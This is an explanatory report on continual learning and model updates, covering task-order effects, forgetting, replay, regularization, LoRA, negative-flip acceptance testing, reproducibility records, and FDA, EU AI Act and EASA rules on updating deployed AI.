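A deployed system encounters its tasks in an order that its designers do not control, so a ranking of methods is useful only if it holds for other orders. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, using networks that predict where road users will be a few seconds later. The four tasks were an urban merge, a highway merge, intersections and roundabouts. The researchers trained four methods in all 24 orders, three times each, for 288 runs. One method was plain fine-tuning, and the other three stored up to 2,000 old examples.

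They measured the distance in meters between a vehicle's true endpoint and the nearest of several predicted ones. Averaged over all four methods, the errors were:

| First task | Error on it right after learning it | Error right after learning, all tasks | Backward transfer | Final error, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| B | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| C | 1.04 | 1.12 | +0.52 | 1.50 |
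| D | 1.32 | 1.45 | +0.54 | 1.48 |

Because these are errors, a negative backward transfer means improvement.

Task order accounted for 71% of the variation in the error right after learning, while the choice of method accounted for only 1%. Almost all of the order effect depended on which task came first. Task A has only 5,378 recordings, compared with 50,905 to 134,269 for the others, and a network that started with A could not learn it. When Li and colleagues excluded the orders that begin with A, order's share fell to 31%, and variation between identical runs became the largest component, at 51%.

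The apparent effect of task order on the rankings was also partly random. Judged by the error right after learning, the four methods ranked in exactly the opposite order for A, B, C, D as for A, B, D, C. The rankings mostly reflected differences in the first stage, which order cannot have caused because the two sequences are identical until the third task. The best method led the second-best by more than the typical variation between runs in only 4 of the 24 orders.

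The final error gave a much clearer ranking. A method called SyReM had the lowest average, 1.08 meters, compared with 1.63 for plain fine-tuning. Its lead was larger than the run-to-run variation in 17 of the 24 orders, and no other method had such a clear lead in any order. Order still affected how well each method did, with SyReM's average final error ranging from 0.87 to 1.99 meters across orders.

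Backward transfer, by contrast, rewarded a bad start. For four tasks, Li and colleagues' version of this measure gives the first task's initial error a weight of

(1/3) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18

because it compares later results with that error after each of the three following stages. A network that begins with an error of 21 meters and ends near 1 therefore appears to improve enormously. By this measure, plain fine-tuning came within 0.03 meters of the best method. An owner who reads that an update method has excellent backward transfer should ask for the final error on each task as well.

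### Choosing which task comes next

If several tasks are available, an engineer can choose their order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that always picks the task least similar to what the model has just learned. Its mathematical analysis covers linear models, where the weights that solve a task perfectly form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Training on a task until its loss is zero moves the weights to the nearest of these solutions.

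Suppose one set of weights, w*, solves every task, so all the surfaces meet at w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, each new task brings the weights closer to w*:

‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w_old − w*‖² − ‖w_new − w_old‖²

A longer step makes more progress toward w*. In two dimensions, each task is a line through w*, and moving from one line to another multiplies the distance to w* by the cosine of the angle between them. One step removes 83% of the distance if the lines cross at 80°, but only 1.5% if they cross at 10°. Picking the most dissimilar task gives the longest available step, so Tsipory and colleagues call the rule greedy.

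Greedy orders did better than random ones in their tests on 50 artificial regression tasks and 50 classification tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. In the classification tests, training changed only a linear layer on top of an already trained network. An engineer can approximate the greedy rule with little computation by picking the task on which the model currently makes the largest error, and 1% of the data was enough to estimate that error.

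Greedy selection can also fail badly. Tsipory and colleagues constructed tasks for which a greedy order that uses each task once leaves an average loss of about one eighth of the maximum, however many tasks there are. For random orders, earlier work proved that the expected loss is at most 13/√k after k tasks. This bound falls below one eighth only after about 10,800 tasks, so it proves that random orders do better only for very long sequences. In practice, their loss may be much lower than the bound. Allowing the greedy rule to repeat tasks prevents the failure. Another option is to start greedily and switch to a random order once the steps become short.

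Nag and colleagues choose the order by trial and error. Their method divides the tasks into small groups, trains a copy of the network in every order within a group, and keeps the best copy. Ten tasks have over 3.6 million possible orders, but dividing them into five pairs requires only ten training runs. The method then combines the result with an older version of the network, giving priority to weights that the earlier tasks do not depend on. With strong experience replay, it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.6% and reduced the standard deviation across the 120 orders from 5.6 to 1.8 points. Training took about four times as long.

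Both approaches require several tasks to be available at the same time. When they are, an owner can often avoid the problem by shuffling the data together, so choosing an order is mainly useful when memory, cost or legal restrictions prevent joint training.

### Similar tasks together or apart

Researchers disagree about whether similar tasks should be next to each other in the training order. According to Tsipory and colleagues, Bell and Lawrence expected in 2022 that this would work best, but their experiments mostly showed the opposite, though not always with statistical significance. Li and Hiratani later also favored placing dissimilar tasks next to each other, and recommended training on the most typical task last. Cao and colleagues, however, found that networks forgot less when similar tasks were close together.

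Cao and colleagues' theory allows for both possibilities. They derived an upper limit on forgetting for models that see each example once. For losses with a minimum curvature μ, it depends on the factor

q = 4(1 − ημ)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples per task. The limit is a weighted sum of the differences between tasks, and the weights depend on the tasks' positions. If q is below 1, the limit is lower when similar tasks are far apart. If q is above 1, or if the loss has no minimum curvature, it is lower when they are close together. With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, for example, the advice changes at about 1,390 examples per task.

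This turning point is a poor basis for real decisions. The 4 in the formula comes from the inequalities used in the proof, not from the training process, and without it the factor would always be below 1. The order with the lowest upper limit also may not cause the least forgetting.

Cao and colleagues placed two similar tasks, with the same categories but different images, one, three or five positions apart in a sequence of six tasks. As the distance increased from one to five, average final accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6% on the rearranged digits and from 23.6% to 21.7% on CIFAR-100. This is somewhat surprising, because at the largest distance the second similar task comes last and could restore what the network had learned from the first. The differences are small, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

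The results apply under different conditions:

| Result | Advice on similar tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipory and colleagues, theory | Apart | Linear model; one set of weights solves all tasks; training on each task continues until its loss is zero |
| Cao and colleagues, theory with q < 1 | Apart | Minimum curvature; each example seen once; many examples per task |
| Cao and colleagues, theory with q > 1 | Together | Minimum curvature; each example seen once; few examples per task |
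| Cao and colleagues, experiments | Together | Small nonlinear networks; each example seen once; no stored examples |

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Tsipory and colleagues point out that training on similar tasks in a row can help if the model has to perform well on each new task as soon as it arrives, because the previous task has just taught it something useful. In their analysis, it is better to put dissimilar tasks next to each other if only the average performance over all tasks at the end matters. Earlier studies that trained a separate model for each task favored putting similar tasks together. But with separate models, training one cannot overwrite what another has learned, so those studies measured only how well one task prepares a model for the next.

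Task similarity may also have no consistent effect on forgetting. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which forgetting was greatest for tasks of intermediate similarity. One plausible reason is that these tasks use the same features but need conflicting answers, whereas very similar tasks need the same answers and very different tasks rely on different features.

An unusual task can make a rule for ordering tasks by similarity look more successful than it is. Li and colleagues tried 300 ways of summarizing the distances between successive tasks and compared them with the results of all 24 orders. The summary they chose had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with four measures of performance, while the position of the smallest task alone had correlations of 0.73 to 0.79. The network's owner would therefore do better to check first whether one task is much smaller than the others, and to avoid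 starting with it if the network has to be usable after the first stage.

### The order of subjects in language-model training

Developers of language models often start with general text and add more code, mathematics and other specialized material later. Early data can make later learning harder. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias, which is a different problem from forgetting.

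The first experiments used small image classifiers. Some networks started with randomly labeled images, while others started on the real task. All then trained mainly on the real task until their accuracy stopped improving. Among narrow networks, those that started with random labels remained clearly worse, but the gap almost disappeared in wide networks. The wide networks also reused fewer of their most active units from the first phase. Apparently, a network with spare units can learn the new task without repurposing the units it used for the old one.

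Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, they used either English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for each model. For the second half, they used mostly English for all of them. At every size, the models that did not start with English had a higher final loss on English text.

This comparison does not isolate order, because the English-first models saw English in both halves of training, while the other models saw it only in the second half. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half was long enough for the models to learn most of what they could. But a model that saw roughly half as much English could be worse at English for that reason alone. A stricter test would train both models on the same amounts of English and code, and change only the order.

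Their remedy has the same problem. They replaced 30% of the training steps in the first half with batches of the English text that was due later. In the tests on billion-parameter models, this reduced both the final loss on English and the combined loss on English and the early material for all four alternatives. The improvement may come from the timing of the English text, its larger share of training, or both.

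### Traces of the training order

Later training does not necessarily erase the effects of the order in which a model saw earlier data. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not rely on what it already knew. Each stage covered different people but asked the same kinds of questions.

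The researchers then recorded the model's activations, the values its units produce while processing a question. They averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto two dimensions, where they lay almost on a straight line in training order. A linear classifier, known as a probe, used the activations to distinguish people the model had learned about in the first stage from those it had learned about in the sixth. It was more than 90% accurate, even for people who were not in the probe's training data.

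Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. When the data were mixed from the beginning, probes could not distinguish the six groups. Shuffling the data later is therefore not equivalent to shuffling it from the start.

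The position along the line mainly reflects how recently the model trained on the data. Repeating an earlier stage at the end of training moved that stage's average to the "most recent" end of the line. More training on a stage also moved its average in that direction. Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall size of the activations did not fully explain the effect.

These traces do not show that the model answers differently, because a probe can detect differences in activations too small to change any decision. The accuracy of 63% also suggests that little of the difference remained. Testing whether an old training order still affects the answers requires measuring churn against a network trained on mixed data.

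### Lost knowledge or lost access

A network that fails an old task may still contain most of what it learned. If the output layer has shifted, the earlier layers can still separate cats from dogs even though the network never outputs either label. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue that this kind of forgetting is common in language models. In their view, the first steps of training on a new task often disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to the old task without destroying that knowledge. They reduced the forgetting by keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training.

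In one of Nag and colleagues' digit experiments, a network learned five tasks in the order 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. Its accuracy on task 5 fell from 93% to 45% when it learned task 3, then rose to 91% when it learned task 4. A network that had lost all its knowledge of task 5 would be unlikely to regain it by learning different digits. But continual-learning methods often retrain the network on stored examples of old tasks, so some of the recovery may have been relearning.

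A tester can distinguish the two explanations by briefly retraining the network on a small sample of the old data. The test needs a control network that never learned the old task but is otherwise as similar as possible, because a few hundred examples may be enough to learn an easy task from scratch. If the original network recovers much faster than the control learns, it must have kept something useful. A stricter version retrains only the last layer and freezes the rest. If accuracy returns, the earlier layers had kept the information.

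Earlier training can also leave lasting effects that are not useful. The small networks in Harwani and Zheng's experiments had low accuracy on the random labels from their first phase, yet that phase still made the real task harder to learn. Likewise, the probes in *Fresh in Memory* detected when a model had learned about a person but did not measure whether it could still recall the facts.

Whether a network has lost old knowledge or only access to it affects how its owner can repair it, though the user of a deployed system gets a wrong answer either way. If only access is lost, the owner may be able to restore the old performance with a few examples and little computation, whereas recovering lost knowledge requires the original data or an earlier version of the network.

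### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a language model forgets also depends on the method used to train it on the new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on the new task.

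They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. A made-up example shows why the two methods can end up at different distances. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in style P 60% of the time and in style Q 5% of the time, and fails in the remaining 35%:

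| Training | Style P | Style Q | Wrong | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0 |
| Supervised, with all examples in style Q | 0% | 100% | 0% | ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 |
| Reinforcement, rewarding any correct answer | 92% | 8% | 0% | ln(1/0.65) = 0.43 |

Both trained models always answer correctly, but supervised training replaced the model's usual way of answering. Reinforcement learning only removed the wrong answers, and no other model that is always correct would be closer to the original.

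Supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found this in a small experiment where they could calculate the correct distribution closest to the original model's and train on examples from it. An owner who has to use supervised fine-tuning can therefore try to collect correct answers generated by the model itself, instead of answers in an unfamiliar style.

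A comparison of how much two methods forget is fair only if both have learned the new task equally well. A method can avoid almost all forgetting by barely changing the weights, but then it learns almost nothing about the new task.

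## Updating a deployed network and judging the update

When new data arrive, the owner of a deployed network can leave it alone, retrain it from scratch on all the data, or update it by a method meant to protect its existing abilities. The options differ in what the owner has to keep and in how much computation an update takes:

| Option | What the owner has to keep | Computation per update |
|---|---|---|
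| Leave the network alone | The network | None |
| Retrain on all data, shuffled together | All the old training data | A full training run |
| Continue training with replay | A sample of the old data, or an old model that can generate some | Training on the new data and the replayed examples |
| Penalize changes to important weights | The old weights and an importance value for each | Slightly more than training on the new data |
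| Match the old network's outputs | A copy of the old network and inputs to run it on | Training plus a run of the old network for each example |
| Train an add-on module | The old network and one small module per update | Usually less than training all the weights |

### Leaving the network alone or starting again

An unchanged network has no negative flips, but it keeps making its old mistakes and may do badly on new kinds of input. One compromise is to keep the network's answers and only teach the system when to withhold them. *ReFrain*, the method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), does this for questions about images. It either gives the answer from its single answer model or abstains. It uses held-out images to set a threshold for abstaining that limits how many correct answers are lost. Such a system makes no new kinds of mistake, but it doesn't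 learn to answer new questions.

Retraining from scratch minimizes the average loss over all N examples, old and new:

L(θ) = (1/N) × (sum of the losses on all N examples)

Researchers often use this joint training as an upper bound on what other methods can achieve, as *SuRe* (2025) does in comparing update methods for language models. It takes a lot of computation when updates are frequent. If data arrive in ten equal portions, retraining after each one means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 portions per epoch, compared with ten for training only on the latest portion. The upper bound applies only to accuracy, so retraining from scratch can still cause more negative flips than a cautious update.

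### Replay

Replay adds old examples to the training on new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ L_memory(θ)

L_memory is the loss on the stored examples, and λ sets how much they count. Reservoir sampling is a common way to choose the stored examples. The program fills a memory with the first M examples, then stores each later example, the n-th, with probability M/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the memory, and the owner does not need to know in advance how much data will arrive.

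*SuRe* compares replay with other methods on T5, a language model that learned two series of tasks, each in three orders. The table gives the average final accuracy, with the range across the three orders in parentheses:

| Method | Standard series | Longer series |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 47.9% (45.3–52.1) | 44.8% (44.0–45.4) |
| O-LoRA | 75.4% (74.9–75.9) | 68.8% (65.5–70.5) |
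| Replay with reservoir sampling | 76.9% (76.5–77.7) | 69.1% (68.3–69.6) |
| N-LoRA | 78.8% (78.4–79.2) | 72.4% (70.3–73.6) |

O-LoRA and N-LoRA train small add-on modules in a way meant to keep what is learned for one task from interfering with the others. On the longer series, replay leads O-LoRA by only 0.3 points, while O-LoRA's results vary by 5 points depending on the order, so the comparison does not show which is better. The gap between EWC and the rest is far too large to be due to order. *SuRe*'s method replays the examples the model predicts least well. This worked better than choosing examples at random, especially on the longer series.

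An owner who had to delete the old data may be able to use the model to generate substitutes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition. The model forgot nothing when its training included examples it had generated. This was a toy experiment. Generated examples can also repeat the old model's errors or leave out rare cases.

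Companies that fine-tune an open-weight language model have a similar problem. According to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the developers of such models almost never publish the training data, which makes ordinary replay impractical. Companies could instead replay public text that resembles the original data, but they can't check how close the resemblance is.

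### Penalizing changes to important weights

EWC stores no old examples. After training on the old data, the program calculates an importance F_i for each weight, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers. Training on new data then minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × sum over i of F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

The method suits owners who aren't allowed to keep personal data, but it performed worst in *SuRe*'s table and in Nag and colleagues' test of 120 task orders. One reason is that it treats each weight separately, although the effect of changing one weight usually depends on the others.

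Storing the importance of every pair of weights would help reduce forgetting. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that this guarantees that a linear model forgets nothing. However, a network with 10 million weights has 10¹⁴ pairs, which would take about 400 terabytes to store as 32-bit numbers.

Levinstein and colleagues studied how strong the penalty should be when tasks arrive in random order. Their penalty treats all weights equally. At stage t, the learner minimizes

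loss on the current task + (λ_t/2) ‖w − w_old‖²

where w_old contains the weights from the previous stage. The tasks are linear regressions, and one set of weights w* solves them all. For k stages, the researchers derived the schedule

λ_t = (13/3) R² × (k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

R measures the size of the largest task's data. With 100 stages, the penalty starts at 4.3R², reaches 8.4R² at the 50th stage and rises to 219R² at the last. An engineer can get a similar effect without a penalty by taking fewer training steps at each successive stage. With a step size of 0.001/R², this means 231 steps on the first task, 119 on the 50th and about 5 on the last.

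With D = R²‖w₀ − w*‖², where w₀ is the starting point, the expected loss averaged over all tasks is at most

- 20D/(k + 1) for the increasing schedule
- 5D ln(k)/k for a fixed penalty of λ = R²(ln k − 1)

In the worst case, no method can make this loss fall faster than in proportion to 1/k, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. The increasing schedule achieves that rate. Levinstein and colleagues' result improves on earlier bounds for training without a penalty, which fall more slowly.

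Under the same assumptions, the loss can never exceed D/2, so the fixed penalty's bound is informative only from 36 stages and the increasing schedule's only from 40. The increasing schedule's bound is the lower of the two only from 51 stages. The schedule also requires the owner to know k in advance. Levinstein and colleagues leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the schedule helps a real network. The schedule also gives every task equal importance, but a hospital that has just bought a new scanner cares most about the latest data, which change the weights least under this schedule.

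### Matching the old network's outputs

Instead of restricting the weights, an engineer can restrict the outputs. Output matching, a form of distillation, adds a penalty for differences between the two networks' predicted probabilities:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α × average of KL(p_old(x), p_new(x))

The inputs x for the second term need no labels, so they can come from recordings made in service. If labels are available, the engineer can apply this penalty only where the old network was right, so that the new network isn't trained to copy the old one's mistakes.

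*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a stricter formulation by Xie and colleagues, who proposed minimizing the loss while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a chosen limit. Counting flips gives no useful gradient, so in practice they relaxed this constraint and trained with a distillation term. This doesn't guarantee that the limit is met, so an owner who uses such a method still has to measure the negative flips afterwards.

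Small margins make both negative flips and flips from sensor noise more likely, so the method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the margins during the update.

A cheaper approach averages the weights of the two networks:

θ = (1 − a) θ_old + a θ_new

In 2024, Schumann and colleagues proposed interpolating between the old and new networks' weights to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains of the update, according to *RAGFlip* (2026). The owner tries several mixing proportions between 0 and 1 on validation data, without further training. This makes most sense when the new network started from the old one's weights, because the weights of two separately trained networks generally don't correspond to each other. Another option is to run both networks and choose between their answers for each input, which doubles the computation.

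### Add-on modules

An add-on module leaves the old weights as they are. In LoRA, the most common type for language models, the engineer adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix W:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the shorter dimension of B and A is 16, the module has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Removing the module restores the old network exactly.

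How well a module protects old decisions depends on when the system uses it. If a hospital's software applies the module only to images from the new scanner, images from the old scanner get the same answers as before, so there are no negative flips among them. This requires reliable information about which scanner produced each image. If the software has to infer the scanner from the image, sensor noise can change the result between two captures of the same subject, which then go through different networks.

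A module's small size does little to prevent forgetting when the module applies to every input. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* warns that fine-tuning a language model can cause catastrophic forgetting even with a small dataset and few steps, and disputes the common belief that LoRA avoids the problem. *Forgetting in Language Models* compared ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and replay at the same low learning rate, 0.00001. It concluded that LoRA may learn less than ordinary fine-tuning without forgetting less, and that forgetting also depends on model size, dataset size and learning rates. N-LoRA's good results in *SuRe*'s table suggest that modules can work well when the training method also limits interference between tasks.

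### An acceptance test

Since none of these methods guarantees good decisions on every old case, the owner needs a test that compares the two versions case by case:

1. Before training, draw old and new cases at random from service, and add rare cases where a mistake would be serious. Label them, store the inputs exactly as received, and never train on them.
2. Write down the required accuracy and the largest acceptable number of negative flips for each type of case.
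3. Run the old and the new version on the same files and the same hardware.
4. Count the cases that stayed right, stayed wrong, became right or became wrong.
5. Accept the update only if it meets every limit.

The test should cover the whole system, because replacing another component can have the same effect as retraining the network. *RAGFlip* measures negative flips after an upgrade to the retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model.

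Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, with 4% negative flips and 6% repairs:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86% | 4% | 90% |
| Old version wrong | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The update fixed 60% of the old errors. But half of the new version's errors are on cases that used to work, and users who had learned where the old system failed will not expect these new failures. Reports of a negative flip rate should state the denominator. Here the rate is 4% of all cases, or 4.4% of the cases that the old version got right, which is the denominator used in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

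The gain of two points may also be due to chance. If b cases became right and c became wrong out of n, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If an update fixes 120 of the old network's errors on 2,000 test cases and introduces 80 new ones, accuracy rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. With 500 cases and the same proportions, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the test can't rule out that accuracy stayed the same.

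*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a language model answers could predict negative flips without running both versions. No signal worked on all three types of task tested.

The frozen set becomes unreliable if the owner uses it to choose among many candidate updates, because the best-scoring candidate may owe part of its score to chance, just as the best of many seeds may. The owner should choose with other data and run the frozen set only on the final candidate. A set containing only cases that the old version got right is also misleading, because it can record negative flips but no repairs.

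### Counting harm by type of case

A negative flip can be a nuisance or a disaster. Suppose the 2,000 cases above come from a screening program, and the owner considers a missed disease 20 times as harmful as a false alarm:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Old version right | 170 | 1,630 | 1,800 |
| Negative flips | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Repairs | 10 | 110 | 120 |
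| New version right | 150 | 1,690 | 1,840 |
| Harm per error | 20 | 1 | |
| Change in total harm | +400 | −60 | +340 |

The update improves accuracy by two points but lowers the share of diseases detected from 85% to 75%. The weight of 20 is debatable, but the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. The update misses 20 more diseases and raises 60 fewer false alarms, so it does net harm whenever a missed disease is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

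The owner should also count negative flips in other groups that matter, such as cases from old and new scanners or from different hospitals. Small groups need extra cases to give a precise rate. Even if there had been no negative flips among the 200 patients with the disease, the true rate in that group could still be up to about 1.5%.

### Separating the update's effect from ordinary variation

Some of the negative flips would have happened without any new data. By Jordan's rule for problems with two possible answers, retraining a 90% accurate network with a new seed changes about 10% of its answers, about 5% as negative flips and 5% as repairs. The 4% in the example is therefore no evidence that the new data damaged the network.

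To measure how much of the difference comes from the change in data or method, the tester retrains the old version on the old data with several shuffle seeds and trains the new version with several seeds. If the retrained old versions average 3.5% negative flips and 3.5% repairs relative to the deployed network, and the new versions average 4% and 6%, the change accounts for only about 0.5 points of the negative flips but 2.5 points of the repairs. Averaging several networks or matching the old outputs would then reduce negative flips more than removing some of the new data would.

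The same networks show which individual losses are systematic. If all five old versions get a case right and all five new ones get it wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a case that every network has a 50% chance of getting right, this pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Among 200 such cases, an average of 0.2 would show the pattern by chance. With three networks of each version, the probability rises to 1 in 64 and the average to about three cases.

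If 30 newly missed diseases appear with only one seed, the owner can reject that network and keep the training method. The acceptance test must include the exact weight file that will go into service, because the results from other seeds do little to predict its individual decisions. Several full training runs may be too expensive for a large language model, but the owner can at least repeat the final fine-tuning.

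Repeated captures of each case let a tester separate the effect of the update from sensor noise. The tester runs both versions on the same stored captures, ideally three per case. If the old version is right on all three and the new one is wrong on all three, the new error is probably lasting. If the answers vary between captures, a single capture could have shown a negative flip, a repair or no change. Comparing the old version's stored answers with the new version's answers to fresh captures would mix the effect of the update with sensor noise. If the old version goes from right to wrong in 1% of repeated captures, this comparison could show about 1% negative flips for an update that changed nothing.

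### Records for replaying a past output

After an accident or a complaint, an owner may have to show how the system arrived at an answer. Replaying it requires these records, each of which has limits:

| Record | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|
| Input as received, byte for byte | The scene or patient, or details that the camera discarded before saving the file |
| Weights, including add-on modules and decision thresholds | The training that produced them |
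| Preprocessing code and settings, including decoder, resizing method and text templates | The original input, if the owner saved only the processed version |
| Software versions, including drivers and libraries | Choices made while running, such as a different kernel under heavy load |
| Hardware type, number of chips and serving batch size | A chip that has failed and is no longer on sale |
| Random seed, if the system samples its answers | The same random numbers from a different generator |

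The owner should also store the original output and its scores, because without them nobody can tell whether the replay succeeded. In a system without a deterministic mode, the output may depend on other users' requests, which the owner may not be allowed to keep. The replay may then give the same decision but with scores that differ in the last digits.

Storing inputs is affordable for many image systems. An uncompressed color image of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so a million of them need about 150 gigabytes. But if the camera produces larger images and the owner saves only the resized versions, the owner can't use them later to test different resizing software.

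Users of a hosted model can't store its weights. They can save their requests and the outputs, which proves what the system returned but doesn't let them reproduce those outputs after the provider changes the model.

### Records for repeating a training run

Repeating a training run requires a different set of records:

| Record | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|
| Training data, with the labels used at the time | Examples that the owner has since had to delete |
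| Arrival order, as a list of the examples in each batch | The examples themselves |
| Seeds for starting weights, shuffling, augmentation and dropout | The same choices after a change in the data or the program |
| Optimizer state: the weights, running averages, step number and learning rate at a checkpoint | The training before that checkpoint |
| Software and hardware versions, with the deterministic settings | Rounding differences from a run without deterministic arithmetic |

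The list of batches is worth keeping alongside the shuffle seed because it is small. At eight bytes per image, the list for the 78,468 X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study would take up about 0.6 megabytes per epoch. If a network is updated in stages, the owner also has to record which version each stage started from and which old examples were in the replay memory.

Training can continue from saved weights without the optimizer state, but it will take a different path. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so a complete checkpoint is about three times as large as the weights alone, or 12 gigabytes for a billion 32-bit weights.

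Deleting a patient's data at the patient's request makes it impossible to repeat the training exactly, although the weights may still reflect those data. The owner can keep the weight file and test results as evidence of what the network did, but can no longer prove how it was trained. Owners should test their records before they need them, by replaying a sample of old outputs and repeating a short part of the training on another machine of the same type.

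### US rules on planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, makes an exception for changes that follow a plan the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorized. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can comply with the law in other ways.

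The December 2024 edition of the guidance gives more precise definitions. The manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria in advance, as in the test described above, and these could include a limit on negative flips. The plan should also cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites, to show whether the update works only with the original hospitals' equipment. The edition covers both manual and automatic updates.

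Generative systems may get separate rules. The FDA published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper raises two problems, non-deterministic outputs and changes to an underlying model that the device's manufacturer may not control. The paper sets no requirements, and comments are due by October 19, 2026.

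### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include noisy inputs. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

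The article sets no numerical limits for flips or churn. Read literally, it requires a consistent level of accuracy and robustness, which a system can have even if an update changes many individual decisions. Article 43 contains a rule similar to the American one. When a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

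These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on July 27 and postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation.

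### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the two causes of variation more directly. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies that apply for approval of systems that assist or cooperate with people:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| LM-07 | Evidence that the training process is reproducible |
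| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability when inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise |
| IMP-07 | An assessment of differences between the training platform and the one used for verification |
| IMP-09 | The same stability tests for the model in the form in which it will run |
| EXP-09 | A way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behavior afterwards |

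The stability tests should cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including unusual ones. For the learning algorithm, EASA mentions replaced data points, noise, labeling errors and random starting weights as possible causes of instability. It does not name data order, but it allows for other causes, so an applicant could include runs with different shuffle seeds. The evidence suggested for LM-07 concerns how much a type of model varies with its training data, and does not require two runs to produce identical weights.

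The aim of EXP-09 is for accident investigators to have enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. This data is part of what is needed to replay an output, but the objective does not list what an owner needs to repeat a training run.

The concept paper is guidance. EASA is still preparing binding rules, which are based on Issue 02 and partly respond to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. It published its first proposal in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. Comments on it closed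 on August 12.
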